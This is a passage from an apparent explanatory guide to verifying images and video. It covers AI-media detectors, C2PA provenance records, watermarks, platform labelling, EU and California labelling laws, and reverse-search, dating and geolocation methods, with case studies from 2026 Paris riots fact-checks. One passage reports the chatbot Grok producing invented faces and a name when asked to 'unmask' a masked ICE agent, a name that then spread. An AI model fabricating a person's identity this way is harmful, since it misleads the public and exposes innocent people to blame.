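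The April version also caught 92% of 16,068 fake images and 80% of 17,039 fake videos that competitors made in late June and early July 2026 specifically to fool detectors. The set contained no genuine files, so the test did not measure false positives.

Fakes with only a small generated area are harder to detect. On another benchmark, the BitMind detector caught 86% of fakes overall at the 0.5 threshold, but only 41% to 53% of those from four systems that fill in part of an existing picture. It still usually scored these pictures higher than genuine ones (AUC of about 0.98 or higher), but often not above 0.5, because most of each picture was real. The four systems are several years old, so the rates could differ for current editing tools. Chandra and colleagues found a similar problem with videos in which only some of the faces were fake, or something other than a face was.

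This matters for images like the retouched photograph of Natalie Harp, in which only her mouth was changed. "Not AI" would correctly describe most of the pixels but not the part that made the picture misleading.

The evidence on voices is older. Lin and colleagues tested only visual fakes, and Miyachi and Uys left BitMind's audio detector out of their study. The remaining figure is Chandra and colleagues' 89% from December 2024, which may be too high. When they couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Fakes that the detectors missed were therefore less likely to be labelled fake. Chandra and colleagues also counted skilled human impersonation, like that in the von der Leyen deepfake, as real audio. This evidence is not a sound basis for estimating how well a detector would do on a voice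 clone from late 2026.

### One thousand misleading items

Suppose a fact-checking team receives 1,000 misleading items, of which 150 are synthetic and 850 are cheapfakes, mostly genuine pictures with false captions. The team runs them all through a detector that catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are illustrative and considerably better than BitMind's on circulating video. The figures below are averages, so some include fractions.

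| | Flagged as AI | "Not AI" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 142.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| Not synthetic | 42.5 | 807.5 | 850 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 185 items, of which about 77% are synthetic (142.5 divided by 185). It labels the other 815 "not AI". That label is excellent evidence about generation here, because it reduces the chance that an item is synthetic from 15% to less than 1%. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust an item, because the chance that the item is misleading is 100% both before and after the test.

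A perfect detector would flag the 150 synthetic items and return "not AI" on the other 850. The number of misleading items with a reassuring verdict would rise from 815 to 850, because the perfect detector would clear the 5% of cheapfakes that the weaker one flagged by mistake. At the rates Miyachi and Uys measured on video with the ordinary threshold, a detector would flag about 204 items, 43% of them synthetic, and clear the other 796.

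Better training can't solve this because the detector doesn't receive the caption. If someone posts the video of Dubai airport twice, once labelled "Dubai" and once "Riyadh", the two files are identical and get the same score, so no threshold can separate the true post from the false one. A chatbot with web access could look up the airport, but it would then be checking the claim rather than the pixels.

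After riots in Paris in October 2026, Lee and Summers (*Fake footage of French riots spreads online*) found AI-generated scenes circulating alongside old footage unrelated to France. A checker who relied on an AI-media detector might have rejected the generated scenes but accepted the old footage, perhaps with more confidence than before the check. Lin and colleagues warn that detectors, and labelling schemes that leave ordinary cheapfakes unmarked, can give this kind of false reassurance.

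### When enhancement produces an "AI" verdict

Enhancement software often uses networks much like those in image generators. When someone uses it to sharpen a blurred face, it predicts what the details the camera never recorded usually look like and redraws the pixels, sometimes across the whole frame. A detector trained to find machine-made pixels may then label a photograph of a real event "AI".

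Whether this is a false positive depends on what the detector is supposed to find. The verdict is correct if the target is any use of machine learning, but users who take "AI" to mean that the scene is invented will wrongly reject a real event. Khanna's photograph of the football game caused the same confusion, although a watermark reader, rather than a trained detector, had found the AI in it.

Some enhancement does harm. In January 2026, an agent of the US immigration enforcement agency ICE shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Genuine videos from the scene showed him wearing a mask. *When AI 'enhances' or 'improves' an image* (2026) describes how people asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" him, and it produced clear pictures of invented faces. Grok also supplied a name, which spread on social media. An "AI" verdict on one of those pictures would be a good reason to disregard the face,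 but it would not cast doubt on the shooting.

When software has enhanced a picture, the checker needs to know which parts it changed, and a single score for the whole picture can't show this. The most useful step is to find the unenhanced version and see whether it contains the disputed detail.

### The "robbed couple" in Paris

During riots in Paris on the evening of 17 October 2026, the police and justice consultant Dominique Rizet said live on the French news channel BFMTV that he had just read police information about an attack on a couple in their eighties. He said someone had robbed them and left them almost naked in the Place de la République. A picture then spread of an elderly couple standing in their underwear near masked rioters. A post on X described it as a photograph of police helping the couple.

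Lead Stories uploaded the picture to a Google tool, which found a SynthID watermark, and to an OpenAI tool, which identified the image as generated with OpenAI tools. Both read watermarks, so their results were more reliable than a trained detector's estimate. Lead Stories still did not use them to decide whether the robbery had happened. Its headline calls the image fake and the incident "unconfirmed", and the article traces the story to Rizet, who had read about the attack but not witnessed it.

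The wording of a tool's result can leave unclear whether AI generated a picture or only edited a real photograph. Maldita.es' *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026) reports a check on the picture in the oldest post its journalists could find, from 18 October. The SynthID tool labelled it as "created or edited" with Google AI, which would also fit a real photograph that someone had sharpened or blurred. A larger, very similar picture had OpenAI's watermark instead. Maldita.es also pointed out heads without bodies and a hand with four fingers, which are hard to explain as light retouching.

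In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers reports that the director of the website Infos-Israel.News told the BBC that her team had created the picture with ChatGPT, without a reference image. The team posted it on 17 October, a day before the oldest copy that Maldita.es had found, and later deleted the post. The Google watermark on the later copy may have come from someone running the picture through a Google tool, though nobody has established this. The original post placed the couple near the presidential palace, while Rizet had placed the attack in the Place de la République. The post was flagged as AI content, but other people shared the picture without saying it was AI-generated.

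None of this settles whether anyone robbed an elderly couple that night. Rizet told the fact-checking service of the newspaper *Libération* that a police source had sent him the information while he was on air, but he did not reply when it asked him to confirm the story. Maldita.es asked the Paris police and had received no answer by 19 October. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) found no official reports confirming such an attack. Summers, writing on 26 October, cites the Paris prosecutor's office as saying it had received no report of such an attack.

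The missing report makes the robbery less likely, because an assault like this would normally reach the police, and Rizet's information supposedly came from them. It doesn't rule the robbery out, since the victims may not have filed a complaint, or a real but less dramatic incident may have become garbled during a chaotic night. The fact-checkers were right to call the picture fake and leave the robbery unconfirmed. *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) correctly reports that the picture is synthetic, but someone who reads only the title could conclude that the robbery took place.

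## Signed provenance records and watermarks

Provenance records and watermarks are information that a camera, editing program or generator deliberately adds to a file. A provenance record is a cryptographically signed statement, attached to the file, that describes its origin and later changes. A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself. Using them takes less guesswork than forensic examination or AI-media detection, which both involve inferring a file's history from the traces left in it.

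The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. A *Washington Post* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database lists Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the group's hundreds of members.

### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street in Porto on 3 March 2026, using a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls them assertions.

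The camera then calculates a hash of the image, a number that a fixed formula produces from the file's contents. A common formula, SHA-256, gives a number with 256 binary digits. Changing one pixel changes about half of those digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash. C2PA's guidance calls this link between record and content a "hard binding".

Next, the camera gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. A certificate identifies the key's owner. Heise online's *Photo news* compares it to the certificate behind the padlock in a web browser. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

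A separate service can add a signed time-stamp. Certificates expire, and the time-stamp lets someone confirm years later that the camera signed the picture while its certificate was valid.

At the newspaper, a picture editor crops and brightens the photograph, so it no longer matches the camera's hash. If the editing program supports the standard, it writes a second manifest when the editor exports the picture and signs it with its own key. The second manifest contains the new hash, a list of the changes and the camera's manifest. C2PA recommends a new manifest for significant events, such as creation or export, rather than for every small adjustment, so the history is a summary. It may show that someone cropped the picture without showing what they cropped out, unless the record includes a small copy of the original.

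The newspaper publishes the picture with both manifests attached, and a reader uploads it to a validation tool. The tool follows the steps in C2PA's specification. It finds the latest manifest, checks the signature and time-stamp, and looks up whether anyone has revoked the certificate. Then it checks the assertions and the earlier manifest, and recalculates the picture's hash. If even one pixel has changed since the export, the new hash doesn't match the one in the manifest and validation fails.

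### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. The signer is usually the company that makes the camera or software, so a reader who relies on the Porto record is trusting that the camera's manufacturer built it to record these facts correctly. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, defines a separate statement for people who want to add their own identity.

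The signature doesn't prove that the scene was unstaged. An actor could have lain down in the floodwater for the photo. The photographer could also have pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood. The camera would sign that picture too, and the camera model and time in the signed record would be correct.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the caption is true either. Suppose someone posts the Porto photograph in November as "Bristol this morning". The caption is in the post, not in the file, so the signature is still valid. A reader who opens the record will see the March date and know that the caption is false. But if someone had posted the photograph on 3 March and claimed that the council flooded the street on purpose, the date would have been correct and the record wouldn't have helped the reader check the claim.

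A time-stamp shows that a file existed by a certain moment, so it is better for exposing old footage than for proving that footage is new. A May 2021 time-stamp on the von der Leyen interview would have been enough to refute the caption about Ukrainian refugees. But someone can open an old, unsigned picture in a participating editing program today and export it with a valid signature and today's time-stamp. A careful checker would notice that the record has no camera entry. A camera's recorded time is weaker evidence than a time-stamp from an outside service, because the photographer may have set the clock wrong.

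An edit history can also expose cut footage. If the original video of Rahul Gandhi had carried a record, and the person who removed the "not" had used software that supports these records, the edited video's record could have listed the cuts and pointed to the original. A checker would then have known to look for the full recording.

A deceiver can avoid all this by deleting the record. As TechInformed explains, C2PA makes provenance information tamper-evident but not impossible to remove. A dishonestly edited copy is therefore more likely to have no record than a broken one.

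### How a watermark works

Records also disappear by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. A watermark can survive some of these because it is in the pixels, which a screenshot copies.

A simplified example shows how a mark can be invisible but still readable. A picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. The generator's operator has a secret list that randomly assigns a plus or a minus to each pixel. The operator raises the brightness of every plus pixel by 1 and lowers that of every minus pixel by 1, a change too small to see.

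To read the mark, the operator subtracts the picture's average brightness from every pixel, reverses the sign for the minus pixels, and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 around its average, chance shifts the final average from zero by about 50 divided by the square root of a million pixels, or 0.05. In a marked picture, the final average is about 1, which is 20 times larger.

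If compression destroys three-quarters of the mark, the result is still about 0.25. That is five times the typical chance variation, and only about one in 3.5 million unmarked pictures would score that high. Someone without the secret list would get a result near 0 from the marked picture and would not detect the mark.

This simple version fails if someone crops the picture, because the list no longer lines up with the pixels. SynthID, a watermarking system from Google DeepMind, uses neural networks instead of a fixed list. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that detects it. The encoder works on finished pictures, so it can mark the output of any generator, but it has to work quickly and without spoiling the picture. The mark can also carry a small amount of data. The system's operators must decide what counts as a positive result and when the decoder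 should return no result.

The decoder can recognise only pictures that someone has passed through the encoder. Google marks its own generators' output, and OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026. But a company may not add the mark, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave out the marking step. The detectors that look for generator traces don't need a mark, but their verdicts are less certain.

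A watermark also doesn't show how much of a picture AI changed, as with Ro Khanna's blurred photograph. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could run it through an AI editor and circulate the watermarked copy.

### Provenance records and watermarks compared

The table assumes that the record or watermark has survived.

| Item | What a provenance record can show | What a watermark can show |
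|---|---|---|
| Recaptioned photograph | That the date is wrong, or the place if the camera recorded it | Nothing, since a camera adds no AI watermark |
| Conventionally cut or slowed clip | The edits, if participating software made them | Nothing |
| Photograph retouched with AI | The original capture and the AI edit | That AI was involved, but not what it changed |
| Deepfake from a participating generator | Which company's tool made it | That a participating generator made or altered it |
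| Deepfake from a generator that adds neither | Nothing | Nothing |

A watermark can identify a deepfake but can't help with a cheapfake unless someone has put the material through an AI tool. A provenance record works in more cases because it can date a genuine recording, but it is much easier to lose.

A missing record or watermark doesn't prove that a picture is genuine or fake. When OpenAI's public verification tool finds neither, it gives no result on whether OpenAI's tools made the picture. A checker would get the same empty result for an unsigned video of Dubai airport, a deepfake from a generator that adds no record or watermark, and a news photograph that lost its record when someone took a screenshot of it.

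### Which devices and generators add them

A few cameras and phones sign what they record. Leica began selling one such camera, the M11-P, in 2023. Nikon added the function to its Z6III in August 2025, mainly for media organisations and other users who need a high level of trust. Google's Pixel 10 phones, also from 2025, attach Content Credentials to photographs taken with their own camera app. *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (gen-ai.news, 2026) counts Apple among the companies engaging with content authenticity, but that doesn't establish that iPhones sign photographs.

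This patchy adoption limits how much provenance records can help expose false captions. People who recaption footage often use old recordings, most of which come from devices that didn't sign them. Even if every new phone started signing its videos tomorrow, a false caption on a video from 2019 would be no easier to expose.

Some organisations sign their own material so that others can confirm where it came from. In October 2026, the British government announced that it was trialling this on some of its content (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). Drawing on the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster, Kodera (2026) argues in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine") that people expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that its role is shifting towards proving that real footage is real. That seems the more realistic use. A valid government signature on a genuine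 announcement is strong evidence of its source. The lack of one on the fake Starmer curfew video would have been only weak evidence that it was fake, since most genuine clips of him don't have one either.

AI generators are further ahead than cameras in adopting provenance records and watermarks. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024 and later added them to videos from its Sora generator. It extended SynthID to audio in July 2026 and announced in October that it was expanding this work to text in the EU. When the *Washington Post* made a video with Sora, the attached record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

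Sora videos also had a visible logo. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that tutorials for removing it appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the app's release. Users could lose the hidden record without trying. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter found that a Sora video kept the record when saved with the download button but lost it when saved with an ordinary right-click and "Save as".

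The same article reports that ChatGPT missed 92% of the Sora fakes, even though OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora. Grok misidentified one Sora video as a broadcast by a fictional programme called "Sora News". A checker needs to use a tool that reads the provenance record or watermark rather than a general chatbot.

Those tools are also incomplete. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies that offer AI generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven companies did not appear to have a dedicated tool. Of the rest, only one company's tool recognised every test image from that company's generator. A checker who doesn't know which generator made a picture may have to try several tools, and can still miss a marked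 one.

### What platforms keep and show

In 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them as AI-generated. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best on images but labelled only 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators.

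Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that results had improved by the second audit, which used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | AI content labelled in the 2026 audit |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

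Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the platform, how Indicator had made the content, and which device it had used for the upload. Some failures began with the generator. Meta, for example, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

At these rates, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated, and the platform labels no genuine pictures by mistake. At LinkedIn's rate, 33 of the 933 unlabelled pictures would be AI-generated, or 3.5%, compared with 10% of all the pictures. At Instagram's rate, the share would fall only to 8.7%. The real drop is probably smaller on both platforms, because Indicator used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and people who want to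 deceive can choose other tools.

A platform that shows no label may still have kept the record. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped drive C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data, but that "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". People outside the company generally can't see the record in that case, unless a downloaded copy still contains it.

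Indicator posted only AI content in its audits, so they don't measure how often platforms keep the capture date on a genuine photograph. A platform could label every deepfake and still remove capture dates, which would help with recaptioned media by showing, for example, that a flood picture is eight months old.

### The Nikon certificates

In 2025, Nikon's Z6III camera gave valid signatures to pictures it should not have signed. Within days of the update that added signing, Z6III owner Adam Horshack discovered that the camera's multiple exposure mode, which overlays several shots, could combine signed and unsigned photographs into one authenticated file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the signing service on 5 September.

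PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then got a camera signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He encoded the picture in Nikon's raw file format, inserted the data into a file from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate, and used the multiple exposure mode to get it signed. The result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, with a signature that passed validation. A picture made this way wouldn't have the reflections or screen pattern that can give away a photograph of a monitor.

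A Nikon camera had signed a picture that it had not taken. Nobody had broken the cryptography, and the signature correctly showed that the camera had signed the file and that the file had not changed since.

Suspending the service only stopped people from installing new certificates, which did not solve the problem. Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking them all was probably unavoidable, since a checker couldn't tell from the signature alone which pictures had come from the exploit. But it also removed support for genuine photographs signed with the same certificates.

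Revocation works only if validation tools check for it. Heise online reports that Horshack showed other validation sites still accepted the falsified images, so the same picture could have received a warning on one site and a clean result on another. For an important picture, a checker should find out whether the signing device has known faults and still compare the scene with other evidence.

### Labelling duties in the EU

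Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places one duty on companies that provide AI generators and another on the people and organisations that use them.

In the European Union, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect them as artificial. The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), providers with systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers older generators as well as new ones.

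Users, whom the Act calls deployers, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without a special tool. The disclosure can be less intrusive for obvious satire or fiction. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

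Under the Commission's guidance, someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons, such as a fake clip of a neighbour, and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to disclose it, unless they regularly earn money from the activity. TikTok accounts that earn money from AI videos of protests would probably have to label them.

The guidance also defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated content, so the duty to disclose doesn't cover a speech slowed with ordinary software or a real video of Dubai airport presented as Riyadh.

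A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the code generally requires providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking, so that detection doesn't depend on one fragile signal. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Midjourney and xAI, the developer of Grok, were not among them. Providers that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

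### Labelling duties in California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. A second law, AB 853, had postponed it from 1 January 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers. The Act requires both hidden ("latent") and visible ("manifest") disclosures, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). The Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text, as the National Law Review notes.

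From 1 January 2027, the California Business and Professions Code's *California § 22757.3.1* (2025) will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), these platforms must also show users what the data reveals about a file's origin and let them view or download the data, and they must not remove it.

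| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output (EU) | Providers of generators | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes (EU) | Professional users | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI images, video and audio, and offer a detection tool (California) | Large providers of generators | 2 August 2026 |
| Detect and show provenance data (California) | Large platforms | 1 January 2027 |
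| Support provenance records at capture (California) | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale from then on |

A violation can cost $5,000 for each day it continues, or about $1.8 million over a year, which is little for a company the size of Meta.

The duties for platforms and device makers could do more about cheapfakes than the duties already in force. Devices could date genuine recordings, and platforms could keep the date attached when people share them. Old footage would gradually become easier to recognise as people replace their phones and cameras, but neither duty requires captions to be truthful.

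### The risk to people who film abuses

A record that proves where footage came from can also expose the person who filmed it. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a scenario from a report by WITNESS, which generally supports transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously send investigative reporters footage she filmed of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed the software. The footage she sends might identify her, even though she hasn't used AI.

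The C2PA standard doesn't require a personal identity, since the signature normally belongs to the maker of the device or software and a person's name is a separate, optional statement. If a statement in the record is sensitive, C2PA's guidance allows people to redact it. The new manifest records the redaction, so readers can see that something was removed but not what it was.

These options help only if the filmmaker knows what her software has written into the file. Removing her name may not be enough. If the record still gives the time and the camera model, a company that knows who was in the building that afternoon could work out who filmed it. The *California AI Transparency Act* bars providers of detection tools from keeping personal provenance data found in submitted files, but this ban doesn't restrict an employer who gets hold of the footage.

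She could give the footage with its full record to reporters she trusts and ask them to publish a copy without the record. If she can't safely do that, deleting the whole record is probably the better choice, even though the reporters will then have to establish the time and place from the footage.

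## Finding the original and checking time and place

Most footage in circulation has no provenance record, so a checker usually finds out when and where it was recorded by looking for earlier copies. An earlier copy may have a date and a description from before anyone added the false caption. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *Image, Tell me your story!*, organise this work around five questions from a verification guide by Shaydanay Urbani:

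1. Provenance: has anyone used the picture before?
2. Source: who made it?
3. Date: when did they make it?
4. Location: where?
5. Motivation: why?

Tonglet and colleagues collected 1,676 pictures that fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated between 2019 and 2023. Out-of-context pictures were consistently the most common type, and wholly fake ones remained a small share. The collection ends before most of the recent growth in AI fakes, so it is a better guide to how fact-checkers work than to what they see now. The fact-checkers answered at least three of the five questions for 87% of the pictures. They mentioned reverse image search in about 86% of their articles, but mentioned geolocation, which means using details in a picture to work out where it was taken, in fewer than 2%.

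### Has anyone used it before?

A reverse image search needs a still image, so a checker with a video first extracts some frames. InVID-WeVerify, a browser plugin, can do this automatically. It has 158,000 users, according to *The Great Retreat*, a white paper from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. The best frames are sharp and contain something distinctive, such as a shop sign or an unusual building, because smoke and blurred crowds look much the same from one riot to another.

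The next step is to search for each frame with more than one search engine. In a test by Tonglet and colleagues, Google's engine found a usable page with an earlier copy for 66.2% of the pictures known to have one. If a second engine did equally well and its misses were unrelated to Google's, the two together would find about 89%. The real gain is probably smaller, because both engines will miss posts visible only after logging in.

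When an image search fails, a checker can search for a description of the picture instead. One picture in the collection shows a military convoy in dry country with mountains behind it. Tonglet and colleagues guessed that it came from the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, and searched for "soldiers convoy war ethiopia tigray truck". The tenth result was the same picture on Getty Images, with a full caption.

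The checker then sorts the copies by date. The earliest copy found may not be the original, but the recording can't be newer than that copy. If that copy is older than the event in the caption, the caption is false, no matter who posted the copy or what they wrote about it. The date on a web page may not apply to its pictures, because an article from 2019 can display a picture added last week.

Two fact-checks give slightly different dates for a clip of street vendors that was shared as looters selling stolen goods in France after the riots of 17 October 2026. Lead Stories found it posted on X on 11 October, while Maldita.es' *Cómo un vídeo del "top manta" en la Gran Vía de Madrid* (2026) dates it to 12 October or earlier. They may have found different posts, or seen the same post in different time zones. Both dates are before the riots, so the clip can't show goods looted on 17 October.

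The longest version is also worth finding, because it may include what an editor cut. Comparing it with the viral version can expose other changes. One picture in Tonglet and colleagues' collection seemed to show the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo supporting Argentina. Someone had changed the image on the television behind him, and the original, from his social media account, showed him supporting Portugal.

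### How software matches copies

Recompressing a picture changes most of its pixels slightly, so software can't find these copies by looking for identical files. It can use a perceptual hash, a short string of bits designed so that similar pictures get similar strings. The cryptographic hash in a provenance record is designed so that even a small change to the data produces a very different string.

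To make a simple 64-bit perceptual hash, software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of squares, removes the colour and calculates the average brightness. Each square brighter than the average becomes a 1, and the rest become 0s. To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ between their hashes. It might treat 10 or fewer differences as a match.

Suppose a picture consists of vertical bands, so all eight rows of the grid are the same. The table shows one row from the original and one from each of three copies.

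| Version | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Bits | Differences in the row | Differences in all 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 60, 50, 190, 170, 70, 40 | 120 | 11001100 | – | – |
| Brightened and recompressed | 209, 191, 71, 58, 201, 181, 79, 50 | 130 | 11001100 | 0 | 0 |
| Left half cropped off | 190, 190, 170, 170, 70, 70, 40, 40 | 117.5 | 11110000 | 4 | 32 |
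| Mirrored | 40, 70, 170, 190, 50, 60, 180, 200 | 120 | 00110011 | 8 | 64 |

The brightened copy matches, although every brightness value has changed. The cropped copy doesn't match, because the right half of the picture now fills the whole grid and most squares contain something different. It differs in 32 bits, which is the average for two unrelated pictures if each bit is random. The mirrored copy differs in every bit because these bands happen to swap places exactly. With an ordinary photograph, the number would usually be closer to 32, which is still far too many for a match.

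If the bits were as random as coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in 10 or fewer bits about once in 100 million comparisons. A search through a billion pictures would return about 10 false matches. Real photographs would produce more because many have a bright sky above darker ground. A person therefore still has to look at the results.

If a frame has been mirrored, a checker can flip it and search again. Cropping is harder to undo because the missing part is unknown. Search engines can compare smaller details within pictures, but a tight crop can leave too little to match. The Google tool that Tonglet and colleagues used returned partial matches as well as full ones.

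### Reusing earlier fact-checks

A search may also lead to a fact-check of the same item. Maldita.es found the vendors clip circulating with the false French caption in at least 13 languages, including Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish. Checkers working in those languages could build on earlier fact-checks. Lee and Summers, for example, took the date of the original post from Maldita.es and added their own check of the location.

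Platforms can use matching to apply one verdict to many copies. According to EFCSN, Meta's European fact-checking programme labelled about 25 million items in the first half of 2025, far more than people could have checked individually. Users who tried to share a labelled item gave up between 53% and 66% of the time, depending on the country.

Copying a verdict is risky if the software compares only the pictures, because someone may post the vendors clip with the correct caption. The software or a person must also check that the claim is the same.

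Finding earlier fact-checks through an ordinary Google search has become harder. For about a decade, Google used ClaimReview tags to show a box in its search results with the claim and the fact-checker's verdict. In June 2025, it announced it would stop, saying the boxes were "not commonly used in Search". EFCSN points out that Google had reported displaying fact-checks this way more than 120 million times in the EU in six months. Both statements could be true, because 120 million is a small share of all searches and the number of times a box appeared doesn't measure how many people read it. Google did not publish the data behind its decision.

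Fact-checks now appear in Google's results as ordinary links, with an extract that Google selects. Full Fact found that in about 10–15% of searches for its recent fact-checks, the extract suggested the opposite of the article's conclusion. In one case, Full Fact had reported a police estimate of 110,000 to 150,000 people at a London rally, but the extract suggested that over a million attended. Readers therefore have to open the article to be sure of its conclusion. Checkers can still search Google's separate index of fact-checks, which both Agência Lupa and ImageWhisperer used for their 2026 counts.

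### Who recorded it?

On 3 October 2026, a Facebook user posted a picture of French firefighters turning hoses on riot police, supposedly to stop them charging at protesters. Facta's *Questo scontro tra vigili del fuoco e agenti antisommossa non c’entra* (2026) identifies it as a still from a video that the French journalist Luc Auffret had posted on Instagram on 29 January. He wrote in the caption that the firefighters themselves were protesting in Lille over staff shortages and working conditions. French news outlets covered the clash at the time. The false claim was plausible because French firefighters were on strike again in October.

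Knowing who filmed something also gives the checker someone to contact. The most useful things to ask for are the original file and any shots taken just before and after it, which someone who merely downloaded the clip is unlikely to have. Contact is often unnecessary for news agency pictures, because the agencies' archives give the date, place and photographer. News agencies were the source of more than 10% of the pictures in Tonglet and colleagues' collection, while at least 13% first appeared on social media accounts. Tonglet and colleagues warn that publishing information about a source can put that person at risk, so a checker may need to confirm a name without printing it.

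### When did they record it?

Cameras usually write the date into the file, but most social media platforms remove it on upload, and few old recordings have a signed capture date. The usual way to date a clip is therefore to find earlier copies of it. A video of police with shields and batons, shared as footage of the French student protests, had been online since at least March 2023, according to Full Fact's *Old video shared as French student protests* (2026).

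If there is no earlier copy, the picture itself may rule out the claimed date. On 17 October, the sun over Paris climbs no higher than about 32 degrees. The shadow of an upright object on level ground is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, so on that day it is always at least 1.6 times the object's height. A Paris video in which people's shadows on level ground are shorter than the people can't be from 17 October. Long shadows don't prove the date, though, because the sun follows almost the same path in late February. Historical weather records can also rule out a date. Heavy rain in the video rules out a day when the whole city was dry, but matching weather doesn't prove the date.

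Tonglet and colleagues found that most real dates fell in the claimed year or the few years before it, so those are sensible years to search first.

### Where did they record it?

For the vendors clip, Lee and Summers used Google Street View to confirm that the scene was next to the entrance of Gran Vía metro station in Madrid. They knew where to look because the original post named the street. Without such a clue, a checker can guess the place from the language on signs, the road markings or the shape of a hill, then compare the frame with photographs of that place. Several matching details are much better evidence than one. Lee and Summers traced another clip, supposedly of looters in a French sports shop, to a Nike store in Los Angeles in November 2023. The inside of a chain store could be almost anywhere, so the CBS News report on the robbery was better evidence of the location than the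 store's interior.

A post can give the right place for a clip but the wrong date. On 5 October 2026, someone posted two clips of burnt cars and people smashing a bus shelter as scenes from the student protests. Facta's *Questi atti di vandalismo non c’entrano con le proteste degli studenti* (2026) traced both to Paris on 24 December 2022. Thousands of people had gathered in the Place de la République that day to remember three people murdered at a Kurdish centre the day before, and some clashed with police. A checker who matched only the buildings would have confirmed that the clips showed Paris but missed that they were nearly four years old.

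### Why did they record it?

A caption can also be wrong about what people in a clip were doing. A video of young men in black dancing with guns circulated as a scene from the student protests. Lead Stories found the men were filming a video for the French rap group 8ZT. Even if they had filmed it near a protest that week, the clip would not have shown armed protesters.

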